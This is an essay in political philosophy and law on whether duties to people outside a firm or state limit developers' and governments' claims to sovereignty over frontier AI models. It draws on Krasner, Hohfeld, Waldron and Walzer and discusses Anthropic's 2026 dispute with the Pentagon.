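# Duties to others as limits on the sovereignty of AI developers and states over frontier models

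## What is claimed, and what a duty to others could limit

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level yet reached. Few firms can train one, because the best models need huge amounts of data, computing power and rare technical talent, which favours companies that are already large or have large backers (Srivastava and Bullock, *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, 2024). OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) train such models in the United States, DeepSeek does so in China, and a small number of others compete with them. These developers decide what to build and when to sell it. The states that host them claim the final say, both over the firms and against foreigners who want a voice. Yet a model might harm people anywhere, most of whom neither own the firm nor are citizens of the state. Political philosophy and international law both bear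 on whether duties to these outsiders can limit what a firm or a state may decide.

A developer makes decisions about training, internal use and release, and a limit on one need not affect the others. Training means adjusting a model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well on a large set of examples. In internal use, the firm's own staff run the trained model on the firm's machines, perhaps to write software or to help build its successor. Release gives people outside the firm access, either through a service that the developer can still alter or switch off, or through published weights, which anyone can copy and nobody can recall. A rule about release alone doesn't limit training or internal use. Outsiders may have a stake in those too, since a thief can steal the weights of an unreleased model, and a model with network access can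 do damage outside the firm before any customer has seen it.

### Four senses of sovereignty

Sovereignty is a body's claim to have the final say over a domain, free from direction by outsiders. The word has several senses that don't always go together, and the usual way to distinguish them comes from *Sovereignty* (1999), by the American political scientist Stephen Krasner. A state has "international legal sovereignty" when other states recognise it as independent and deal with it as a fellow state. "Westphalian sovereignty", named after the peace treaties of 1648, is the exclusion of outside authority from a territory. Krasner's later comment, *Recognition*, glosses it as autonomy. "Domestic sovereignty" covers how a state organises authority at home and whether it can enforce its decisions. "Interdependence sovereignty" is the ability to regulate what crosses the border, and a review of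 Krasner's book quotes his list of examples, which includes information and ideas as well as people and pollutants.

A state can have some of these and lack others. Taiwan governs its territory effectively although most states do not recognise it. A government that has in practice lost a civil war may keep its seat at the United Nations while controlling only part of its capital.

All four kinds of sovereignty in Krasner's scheme appear in AI policy. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) uses the scheme to sort national programmes. It places European plans for "sovereign clouds", which keep data on European soil, under interdependence sovereignty. It classes South Korea's effort to build its own language models as Westphalian. That effort gathered force after GPT-4 described ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Korea and Japan, contrary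 to the Korean government's position. The paper's example of international legal sovereignty is an AI handbook that Singapore and Rwanda developed through a forum of 108 small states, which hope to have more influence as a recognised bloc than individually. Domestic sovereignty can have rival claimants within one country, as in Canada, where Indigenous nations have asserted ownership and control of their own data against the federal government since 1998.

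A government makes a Westphalian claim when it says that no foreigner may tell it which models its firms can train. This is a claim about authority, and it can be sound even where the government's control is poor. Interdependence sovereignty is nearly all about control, and here other states have an interest too. If a model released in one state helps criminals attack hospitals in another, the second state has lost some control over what enters its territory, as it would with smoke from a foreign smelter. Yew and colleagues quote the scholar Stoekl, writing about natural resources: "one nation's enhanced sovereignty is another's endangered sovereignty." An appeal to sovereignty therefore doesn't automatically favour the state that hosts the developer, because the states affected can appeal to sovereignty too.

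Krasner himself thought the Westphalian principle had only a weak influence on how rulers act. He calls the whole institution "organized hypocrisy", meaning that its norms are long-lived and that rulers often break them. This finding is about behaviour and leaves open whether a state does wrong when it sets the principle aside.

Firms fit the scheme badly. No state recognises a company as a fellow state, and a company has no territory from which to exclude anyone. Some firms do have something like control. Srivastava and Bullock report the view of Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that big technology companies have in effect become "independent, sovereign actors" in the digital realms they created. Srivastava and Bullock are more cautious. They expect states and firms to keep both cooperating and fighting over AI, with states seeking sovereignty over the technology while relying on private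 technology to govern. They also quote a French government commission, which warned in 2024 that the country's "lag in the field of artificial intelligence undermines our sovereignty". Some firms now meet this demand by selling governments "sovereign" data centres and models, and Yew and colleagues think this may let the sellers define the word to suit themselves. Being able to decide does not give a firm the right to decide. A firm that claims a right to the final say has to base it on something other than its size, usually property or the freedom to do business.

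### Negative and positive duties

A negative duty is a duty not to do something to others, such as assault them. A positive duty is a duty to help or protect others, such as by feeding the hungry or sharing a medicine. Each kind of duty can have a corresponding right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) describes a negative right as entitling its holder to non-interference, and a positive right as entitling its holder to some good or service.

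The distinction matters here because outsiders share few institutions with a foreign developer. The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that, where no health system exists, it's hard to say who has to fulfill a positive right to health care or how much care they owe. A right not to be assaulted doesn't raise this problem, since everyone has the duty to respect it and knows what that requires. A villager in Peru may struggle to show that a company in California has a duty to share the benefits of its models with her, but she needs no treaty or common government to say that it has a duty not to harm her.

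Respecting a negative duty can take much positive work. A developer that wants to avoid harming strangers has to test its models and guard the weights, just as a chemical plant has to maintain its valves. The contrast between negative and positive duties also fades once they have to be enforced. Stephen Holmes and Cass Sunstein, whom the encyclopedia cites, point out that someone has to pay for police and courts even to protect people from assault. The duty not to harm may require only restraint, but enforcing it against a frontier developer would require inspectors, laboratories and probably agreements between states.

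### What a right is made of

Both the firm and the state claim a "right" to decide. In *Fundamental Legal Conceptions* (1919), the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers use that word for several legal relations and switch between them without noticing.

If X owns a salad, he has a liberty to eat it (Hohfeld's term was "privilege"), which means only that he has no duty not to. He also has a claim against other people, each of whom has a duty to him not to interfere with his eating. He has a power, which is the ability to change these relations. He can pass his rights to a buyer by selling the salad, or free a friend from her duty not to take any by saying "help yourself". Finally, he has an immunity, which means that others lack the power to change his position, so his neighbour can't sell the salad or give third parties permission to eat it.

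People confuse liberties with claims because the two often occur together. Hohfeld shows that each can exist without the other. Suppose four other people own a salad and tell X that he may eat it if he can, but don't promise to let him. X has a liberty to eat the salad but no claim to be allowed to, so an owner who stops him by holding on to the dish doesn't wrong him. Now suppose X owns the salad but has contracted with Y never to eat it. X has lost his liberty with regard to Y, though he keeps it with regard to everyone else. Y still has a duty not to eat the salad, so X keeps his claim against Y.

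A liberty does not by itself give other people a duty not to interfere with it. Hohfeld used the distinction to make this point against Lord Lindley, an English judge who had reasoned that because a trader is at liberty to deal with whom he likes, everyone else has a general duty not to prevent him. Hohfeld wrote that whether a claim should accompany the liberty is "ultimately a question of justice and policy", so someone has to argue for the claim on its merits.

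Put in these terms, a claim to sovereignty over the development of frontier models joins three elements:

- a liberty to build: the firm or state has no duty not to train, use or release the model;
- a claim against interference: others have a duty not to stop it;
- an immunity from outside direction: others have no power to impose new duties on it or to take the decision out of its hands.

A state that hosts a developer asserts all three against the rest of the world. A firm may also assert all three against foreigners, but its immunity against its own government is usually weak, because governments have wide legal powers to regulate companies and take over their property. Ownership doesn't remove such limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the owner of an ordinary computer has no liberty to use it as a weapon or to break into someone else's machine, and that the state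 may be able to seize it as evidence.

Because these relations hold between particular parties, permission from one party doesn't by itself remove a duty owed to another. Suppose a government licenses a developer to release a model. The licence removes any duty the developer had to that government to hold the model back. If the developer also has a duty to people abroad not to expose them to some harm, that duty remains unless the government has the power to waive their claims, and it is hard to see how it would have acquired that power.

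### Losing the liberty, keeping the claim

A duty to others directly limits the liberty to release a model, because owing people a duty not to release it means having no liberty, with respect to them, to do so. If outsiders have a claim that a developer not harm them, and releasing the model would harm them in the relevant way, then the developer may not release it, however good its title to the hardware. The same reasoning applies to a state that would authorise the release.

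But the other two elements remain. If a developer has no liberty to build a model, it doesn't follow that a foreign government may stop the developer or that anyone may give it orders. Lord Lindley wrongly inferred from a person's liberty that others had a duty not to interfere. A critic who infers from the absence of a liberty that others have no such duty makes the inverse mistake. Both inferences need a further premise.

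The philosopher Jeremy Waldron gave the best-known defence of the gap between having a duty and being open to its enforcement in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981). A man wins a lottery, spends all the money on racehorses and champagne, and gives nothing to a charity in desperate need. He may well act wrongly, but it doesn't follow that his neighbours may take his money or lock him in until he donates. On Waldron's account, the man's right to spend the money this way means that others have a duty not to interfere, even if he has a duty to act otherwise. Ori Herstein, in *Defending the Right to Do Wrong*, calls this a right against the enforcement of a duty and bases it on personal autonomy, arguing that a person's life is their own only if some of their choices, including bad ones, are protected.

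*Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) disputes that autonomy needs such rights. It contends that people can form their characters well enough by choosing among permissible acts, some better than others, and traces the intuition behind Waldron's cases to a principle of caution. *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, includes the objection that Waldron has shown at most a right against certain kinds of interference. For example, a man who says racist things may have a right not to be bludgeoned, but others may still talk over him. Both criticisms narrow Waldron's right, but neither makes the fact that someone acts wrongly enough to show that a given person may stop him by given means.

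A more serious difficulty is that the lottery winner violates nobody's rights. William Galston replied to Waldron in 1983 that the thesis could cover only wrongs that violate nobody's rights. In *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?*, Christopher Heath Wellman (2021) presses this objection against the political theorist Anna Stilz, who had argued that legitimate states have a right to do wrong much as individuals do. Wellman holds that individuals have a claim against interference when they act badly but permissibly, and that they have no such claim when they would violate the rights of others. He adds that even if collective self-determination did protect a state that treats its own citizens unjustly, it would not morally protect the state when it violates the rights of outsiders.

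If Wellman is right, as he probably is on this point, a developer or state that would violate outsiders' rights can't defend itself by appealing to Waldron. It loses both the liberty to act and its claim against at least some interference, but outsiders don't thereby gain authority over it. Suppose X is about to serve spoiled salad to a table of strangers. One of them may surely knock the plate from his hand, but this doesn't give her the power to run his kitchen or fine him. Likewise, even if a model would wrong outsiders, they need some further basis for the authority to direct how models are built, perhaps a treaty that the state has signed. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that only harm to others justifies coercing a person, provides a condition for coercion but doesn't establish who may coerce.

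A duty still matters when no one has authority to enforce it. It gives the developer a decisive reason to hold back and its engineers a reason to refuse the work, and it entitles outsiders to object and perhaps to demand compensation. Other kinds of pressure, from refusing to trade to using force, need a separate justification.

Most of the argument over who should have the final say on frontier models is between three positions. The first is that developers should be free to train and release what they see fit, subject only to the laws that bind any business. The second is that the final say belongs to the state that hosts the developer because, as the American political theorist Michael Walzer says of states generally, it protects the common life of a people, and foreigners should respect what it decides. The third is that firms and states both have duties to outsiders, above all the duty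 not to harm them, so neither may build or release a model in breach of those duties, regardless of who has the authority to enforce them.

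## The case for developers' freedom to train and deploy

People who think developers should decide for themselves what to train and release usually appeal to some combination of ownership, free inquiry, free speech, developers' knowledge of their own models, and the value of having capable organisations that the government doesn't run. Some of these grounds support what Hohfeld called a liberty to build, while others support an immunity against being told how to build. Nearly all are older than frontier models, and it isn't obvious how much of a developer's work they cover.

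### Property and contract

A developer buys or rents chips, pays for electricity, hires engineers, and ends up with a file of weights that didn't exist before. In the best-known libertarian account of property, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argues that people who acquire things without force or fraud may use them as they choose, and that a government that takes over that choice claims part ownership of their labour, and so of them. The same reasoning covers contracts. If a developer may keep its model to itself, it may also let customers use it on terms both sides accept, and refuse customers who want other terms.

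This covers much of what happens between a developer and the people who deal with it voluntarily, but little of what happens to anyone else. Nozick gives the example of a knife, which its owner may leave anywhere except in someone's chest. Ownership of a model's weights is limited in the same way, and a contract doesn't bind strangers. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster using a chatbot never agreed to the terms of service.

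The developer's ownership of the model is also open to some doubt, since Nozick makes ownership depend on how people acquired a thing. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. The settlement weakens the claim that the developer owes nothing to anyone for the model, though it doesn't give authors the final say over it.

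### Association and research

Freedom of association lets people combine for a purpose without asking an official whether it is a good one. A company of researchers who want to build a new kind of machine seems to fit that description. But American constitutional law gives its strongest protection to groups that exist to express a view. Frontier developers sell products, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote in her concurrence in *Roberts v. United States Jaycees* (1984) that commercial association gets only minimal protection.

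Freedom of research has a firmer textual basis, since states that join the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) undertake to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research". The argument for this freedom is that nobody knows in advance what an inquiry will find, so an official who must approve it beforehand will tend to block useful work along with dangerous work. But the Covenant also permits legal limits that promote the general welfare, and the United States has never ratified it. Scientists also accept limits on method. A doctor may study any disease, for example, but may not infect people without their consent. By the same reasoning, freedom of research supports training a model for study fairly well, so long as the training endangers nobody, but gives little support for selling that model to millions of customers.

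### Code and chatbot output as speech

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department classed the program as a munition and told him he needed an export licence. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, so a rule that let officials stop its publication at their discretion was an unlawful restraint on speech.

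The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) stressed that it did not hold all software to be expressive, though software developers often cite the case as having established that code is speech. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before more judges, but the government loosened its export rules and the rehearing never took place. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech. It still upheld an order against posting the program online, because code performs functions as well as communicating, and a government may regulate those functions.

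A paper on training methods is plainly speech, and training code that other engineers can read comes close to Bernstein's program. Published weights are harder to classify, because researchers study them but nobody reads billions of numbers to follow an argument, and publishing them also gives people a working model. A training run that stays inside a data centre doesn't communicate anything to anyone.

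*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) raised the separate question of whether the First Amendment protects a model's output. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, after her fourteen-year-old son became attached to one of its chatbots and killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. But she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech, and she treated the app as a product only where the complaint concerned defects in its design, not the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no appellate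 ruling.

Even if developers won on all these questions, their protection would be limited. The First Amendment restrains only American governments, so it gives no immunity from foreign law, and Americans who use words to commit fraud or defamation are still liable.

### The right to compute

Montana's legislature tried to fill some of these gaps with its Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025. The Act bases its protection on both property and free expression. Any government restriction on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts apply a similar test to laws that burden fundamental rights, and governments often fail it. The Act protects computer use itself, so a developer wouldn't have to show that a training run expresses anything.

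The Act's protection extends only to lawful purposes, so it arguably lapses wherever another valid law forbids the purpose. The Act lists interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud and protecting people, especially minors, from harmful deepfakes. The operator of an AI system that controls critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy. So the legislators who wanted a right to compute already accepted that harm to others could override it. As a state statute, the Act can't bind Congress, foreign governments, or California, where several of the largest developers have their headquarters.

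### What developers know

Developers' staff seem best placed to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. They chose the data, watched the training and ran the tests, whereas an official may see only a summary. On this argument, outside direction would mostly lead to less informed decisions.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center and other American think tanks, thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He proposes a statute allowing the government to authorise as many private certifying bodies as it sees fit, and to oversee them. Developers could choose to join. If the private body found that a developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort liability (being sued for damages by people it has wronged) for its customers' misuse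 of its models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and how they verify compliance. Ball includes safeguards against developers choosing whichever body has the weakest requirements.

If a criminal used a certified developer's model to write software that wiped a clinic's records, the clinic could sue the criminal but could not sue the developer in tort. If the model wiped the records by mistake while the clinic was using it properly, the protection wouldn't apply, because there was no misuse. Claims under other statutes, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws, would also survive. A developer that stayed out of the scheme would remain under ordinary tort law, so Ball describes the scheme as competing with the status quo. He would have the overseers look at the firm as a whole, because models change almost weekly. Their oversight would then include models that the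 firm uses only internally.

Ball favors light regulation, so his concessions carry some weight. He concedes that even experts only partly understand how these systems work and how to control them, and that they may not yet understand most of it. If that's right, developers know more about their models than anyone else but still don't know enough to vouch for them. Their knowledge is a reason to consult them and perhaps to let them do much of the testing, but a poor reason to let them decide alone. Ball also accepts that free societies have a legitimate interest in preventing catastrophic misuse, so he is defending freedom under supervision.

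His bargain also lacks the clinic's consent. The statute would take away its right to sue in exchange for precautions by the developer. That may be a good exchange, since most people would rather not have their records wiped at all, but only if the standard of care is high enough. A clinic in another country would be in an even worse position, because it would have had no vote on the statute. An American law might bar it from suing in American courts but, like a government licence, would probably not remove any moral duty owed to it.

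Zexun Wang, of the Toronto company Ond Holdings, attacks the argument from knowledge more directly in *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026). He uses "frontier-provider sovereignty" for the view that whoever makes the most capable models should have privileged authority over them because it understands them best, and he objects that this gives the provider "authority without consequence". Suppose a bank's AI agent is about to send customer records abroad. The developer may know how often the model makes mistakes, but only the bank knows what it promised its customers and which regulator will fine it. Wang would therefore give the final say over such an action to the deployer, the organisation that uses the model and answers for the result. He compares official guidance from the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and finds that it mostly spreads responsibility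 among several parties, with the EU leaning furthest towards the provider.

The charge is fair, but it doesn't apply to the decision to release a model. Wang himself thinks strong provider authority is still justified there, because providers can see some dangers before their customers can. Anthropic is also a slightly odd choice as his main example of provider sovereignty, since the essays he cites by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, call for testing and auditing frontier models and blocking the release of any that fail. A developer that asks for this is offering to give up part of the final say. Wang also has an interest in the answer, because the paper recommends a system he introduced in earlier work for recording and approving AI actions.

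His principle also implies more than he wants. If authority should go to whoever bears the consequences, it is hard to see why only the deployer should have it. A hospital may pay damages when its system orders the wrong dose, but the patient is poisoned.

### Independent firms as a check on the state

Another defence of developers' independence is based more on the dangers of government than on the merits of firms. A state that controlled frontier models could use them to watch or coerce its own people, and if every developer had to obey officials, nobody who controlled such a model could refuse. In 2026 Anthropic refused to do as officials asked in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

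Judge Rita Lin set out the facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon's contract terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

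Amodei's case to the Pentagon was largely an argument from knowledge. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He said the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and that he did not want to second-guess military expertise. Anthropic also argued that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", which is closer to an argument from association. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

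The Pentagon's answer was mainly about authority. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never "hold any veto power" over the department. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by the radio station WFMD said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the two restrictions would not have prevented anything the Pentagon planned to do, but would have left a private company with some say over military operations. Thayer (2026) put the principle more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the government. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but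 a military that depends on a supplier can't plan properly if the supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

Wang's argument at least partly supports the Pentagon here, because the Pentagon was the deployer, knew the operations and would answer for them. But Anthropic knew better than the Pentagon how often Claude would get things wrong.

Hegseth had made two threats that were hard to reconcile. He might exclude Anthropic by naming it a "supply chain risk", or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and told military contractors not to do business with the firm. The department then formally designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

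On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism of the government, and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. The statute before her concerned sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. The restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

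The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled the other way on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a two-to-one majority. The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The fear was that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage", a phrase MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes from the opinion. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, objected that a contractor would now have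 to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

The courts disagree partly because the two statutes are worded differently, but they also read the government's motives differently. Judge Lin seems to be right about the sweeping measures of 27 February, since fear of hidden flaws in military software doesn't explain ordering contractors to stop buying Claude for unrelated work. The narrower exclusion from Pentagon contracts is easier to explain, given the failed negotiations. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) nonetheless criticizes the breadth of the appeals ruling, and asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection is now a supply chain risk too.

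On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no firm can promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, given its record of reversing panels that sided with the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

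The courts have so far protected something narrower than a freedom to set the terms on which a government uses AI. Judge Lin took it as undisputed that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, and she protected Anthropic's speech criticizing the government, not Claude's output. Neither court had to decide whether the government could force a developer to sell, because Hegseth never carried out that threat.

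One firm's refusal is also a fairly weak check on the state. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and a government that can buy elsewhere loses only the difference in quality between the models. A joint refusal by several developers would be a stronger check, but it would give a few executives a great deal of influence over defence policy. Critics who describe large firms as private governments would ask what limits those firms' power.

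### Refusal, disobedience and duties to others

Some defenders of corporate conscience would go further and say that a firm may sometimes break an unjust law openly, as individuals do in civil disobedience. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. People who engage in it normally try the ordinary channels first, and they accept the legal consequences, which helps to show that they are sincere.

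Anthropic's stand was public and nonviolent, but the company broke no law. It turned down a contract term, as any supplier may. The idea of corporate civil disobedience would have mattered only if the government had used the Defense Production Act and Anthropic had still refused. Even then, the comparison with a protester would have been strained. A company can't go to prison, and it can pass a fine on to shareholders and staff who may disagree with the protest. Its lawyers and lobbyists also make it harder to show that the ordinary channels failed. Sincerity is difficult to judge too, because a firm can profit from a reputation for principle. Anthropic told the court that it stood to lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which is some evidence that it meant what it said. None of this proves that a firm should obey every order, since its staff would still have moral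 reasons not to take part in a grave wrong. But it suggests that the case for refusing should rest on the wrong itself and the people who would suffer it, and that the company's conscience adds little.

Amodei did appeal to such people when he said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Catholic theologians backed the company in court, arguing that its position conforms with Catholic teaching. So in the best-known case of a developer defending its independence, the company invoked duties to others against its own state. But those duties did not protect everyone equally. Its rule on surveillance protected Americans, while its terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for some intelligence work against foreigners. Its rule on weapons did more for foreigners, since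 many of the people an unreliable weapon might kill by mistake would be foreign civilians.

A developer that relies on such duties can't easily confine them to its disputes with the government. If Claude is too unreliable to make lethal decisions for the Pentagon, then people whom an unreliable model might kill have the same complaint when the customer is a private company, or when Anthropic is deciding whether to release the model at all.

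## The case for state sovereignty, and Walzer's account of it

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was between a firm and its own government, and no foreign state had a say in it. Governments generally want to keep foreign states out of such disputes. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. China's government appeals to sovereignty more openly. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 lists respect for sovereignty among the principles for international cooperation on AI, although it also favours making rules through the United Nations.

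American officials disagree about how much sovereignty other countries should want. According to *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, a newsletter essay from June 2026, Kratsios told governments at a summit in India in February that they could have sovereign AI immediately by adopting American technology while their own companies caught up. On 23 June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called digital sovereignty a trap, saying that countries that insisted on owning everything would end up with small copies of last year's inventions. On 12 June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models, reportedly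 lost access too. The essay points out that neither Kratsios nor Helberg explains how a country that builds on American technology can be sure Washington won't withdraw it.

Other governments were worried about this well before the order. Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, describes "strong" AI sovereignty as complete domestic control over data, computing power, talent and energy, and "weak" AI sovereignty as leaving some of these under the control of trusted allies. He saw policy discussions in India, China, Japan and Canada moving towards the strong kind, while France was promoting its leading developer, Mistral, as a national champion. Governments also have a non-military reason to collect data and train models themselves where people speak languages such as Arabic, Thai or Punjabi, because models work markedly worse in these languages than in English. Frazier still thinks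 the trend is bad, because he expects states that treat AI as a strategic asset to spend on weapons at the expense of medicine and education.

Officials rarely explain why foreigners should accept these claims. Michael Walzer gives a reason, though he was writing about war, decades before frontier models existed.

### The common life that a state protects

Walzer had opposed the American war in Vietnam and wanted to work out what makes aggression a crime. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) defines aggression as the use or imminent threat of force against another state's territory or political sovereignty. To explain why this is wrong, he had to explain why states have rights to territory and sovereignty.

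Walzer starts with individuals, who have rights to life and liberty. The rights of states are "simply their collective form", and they rest on the consent of the members. He uses the idea of a social contract only as a metaphor for how people who live together for a long time, cooperate and go through the same events gradually make what he calls a common life. The state claims to protect this common life, and the lives of the people who share it, against outsiders. In *The Moral Standing of States*, Walzer (1980) adds that the contract is of the kind Edmund Burke described, between the living, the dead and those not yet born.

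This makes a state's rights conditional. If its people have no common life, or if the state doesn't defend the one they have, defending the state may have no moral justification. Walzer thinks most states meet this condition, at least to some degree.

Walzer distinguishes a state's claim to its territory from ownership. In 1870 France and Germany both claimed Alsace-Lorraine. Germany cited old titles and a shared language, while France cited two centuries of government. Walzer thinks the inhabitants' loyalty to France should have settled the matter. Even if they had all been tenants of the Prussian king, he writes, the king would have been wrong to seize his own land, because tenancy decides only who collects the rent. He also accepts the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's qualification that an unjust annexation can become legitimate over time if most people in the territory stop wanting to rejoin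 their former state.

So a government that relied on Walzer would have to justify its authority over frontier models by arguing that its people are entitled to shape the policies that shape their lives, not that its citizens own the chips. That is a good argument for letting Thailand decide whether its schools should use a Thai model, or letting Canada decide whether its police may use an American one. It is a weaker argument for letting the United States alone decide whether a developer may publish weights that anyone in the world can download, since that policy shapes other people's lives too.

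### Why foreigners should presume a fit

Many governments repress the common life they are supposed to protect. Walzer's critics thought that such governments had no rights against foreigners, and the 1980 essay is his reply. He agrees that a tyrant has no claim on the people's allegiance. In his view, citizens have obligations to one another, and the government is merely their instrument. But he denies that foreigners may therefore treat the tyrant as an outlaw, because foreigners face the whole state, which he defines as the union of people and government.

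Foreigners are badly placed to say that this union is a sham. They don't know enough of the country's history, and they have no direct experience of the loyalties and resentments that hold it together or pull it apart. They can speculate, but Walzer thinks they shouldn't act on speculation. They should presume that there is a "fit" between the community and its government, and that they are dealing with a people governed according to its own traditions rather than with a gang. Like other presumptions in law and morality, he says, this one holds until someone rebuts it.

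A second presumption follows from the first, that if foreigners invaded, the citizens would believe they had an obligation to resist and would do so. Whether they really have that obligation depends on what kind of state they live in, and foreigners are free to argue that they don't. But if large numbers of citizens believe they should fight, for whatever reason, an attack on their state is aggression. If nobody comes forward to fight, the invasion is a lesser crime or perhaps no crime at all.

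Walzer's best evidence for foreigners' ignorance comes from civil wars and revolutions. In most civil wars, he says, people hide, claim to support whichever army controls their village, or try to guess the winner, so nobody can tell which side the majority favours. Public opinion is no easier to judge under an established tyranny. When he wrote, Iran's revolution had just brought down the Shah, in a surge of political feeling that had not been visible before. An outsider who had concluded a few years earlier that Iranians would never free themselves would have been wrong.

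Foreigners' ignorance is a real difficulty, but it can't support the whole theory. Foreigners sometimes know a great deal about a country, and exiles may know more than most residents. If ignorance were the only reason for the presumption, it would weaken whenever the evidence improved. Walzer's second reason is respect, which he says foreigners owe to a historic community and its internal life. He would forbid Sweden to turn Algerians into social democrats with a painless chemical even if social democracy were far better than what they have, so his objection doesn't depend on a lack of information.

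The second reason owes much to John Stuart Mill's 1859 essay on non-intervention. As Walzer explains it, Mill thought that a foreign army can't make a people free, just as force can't make a person virtuous. People acquire the habits that free institutions need by struggling for those institutions. A state whose citizens have tried and failed to win free institutions can therefore still be self-determining, but it stops being so if a neighbour installs those institutions for them. Mill made an exception for peoples he considered barbarians, who he thought would benefit from foreign rule. Walzer drops the exception, saying that any line based on development would leave barbarians on both sides.

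### Legitimacy at home and abroad

A state can be illegitimate to its own citizens and still have a right to be left alone by foreigners. Walzer thinks both judgments can hold because the first is meant for the state's citizens and the second for foreigners.

The first judgment is for citizens, who have to decide whether to obey or rebel. Walzer's standard here is demanding. A government is legitimate only if it represents the political life of its people, and he thinks an undemocratic one can't, whatever the people believe. They may rebel against such a government whenever they like, but they may also decide not to, perhaps because they expect to lose, are used to the government, or are loyal to its leaders.

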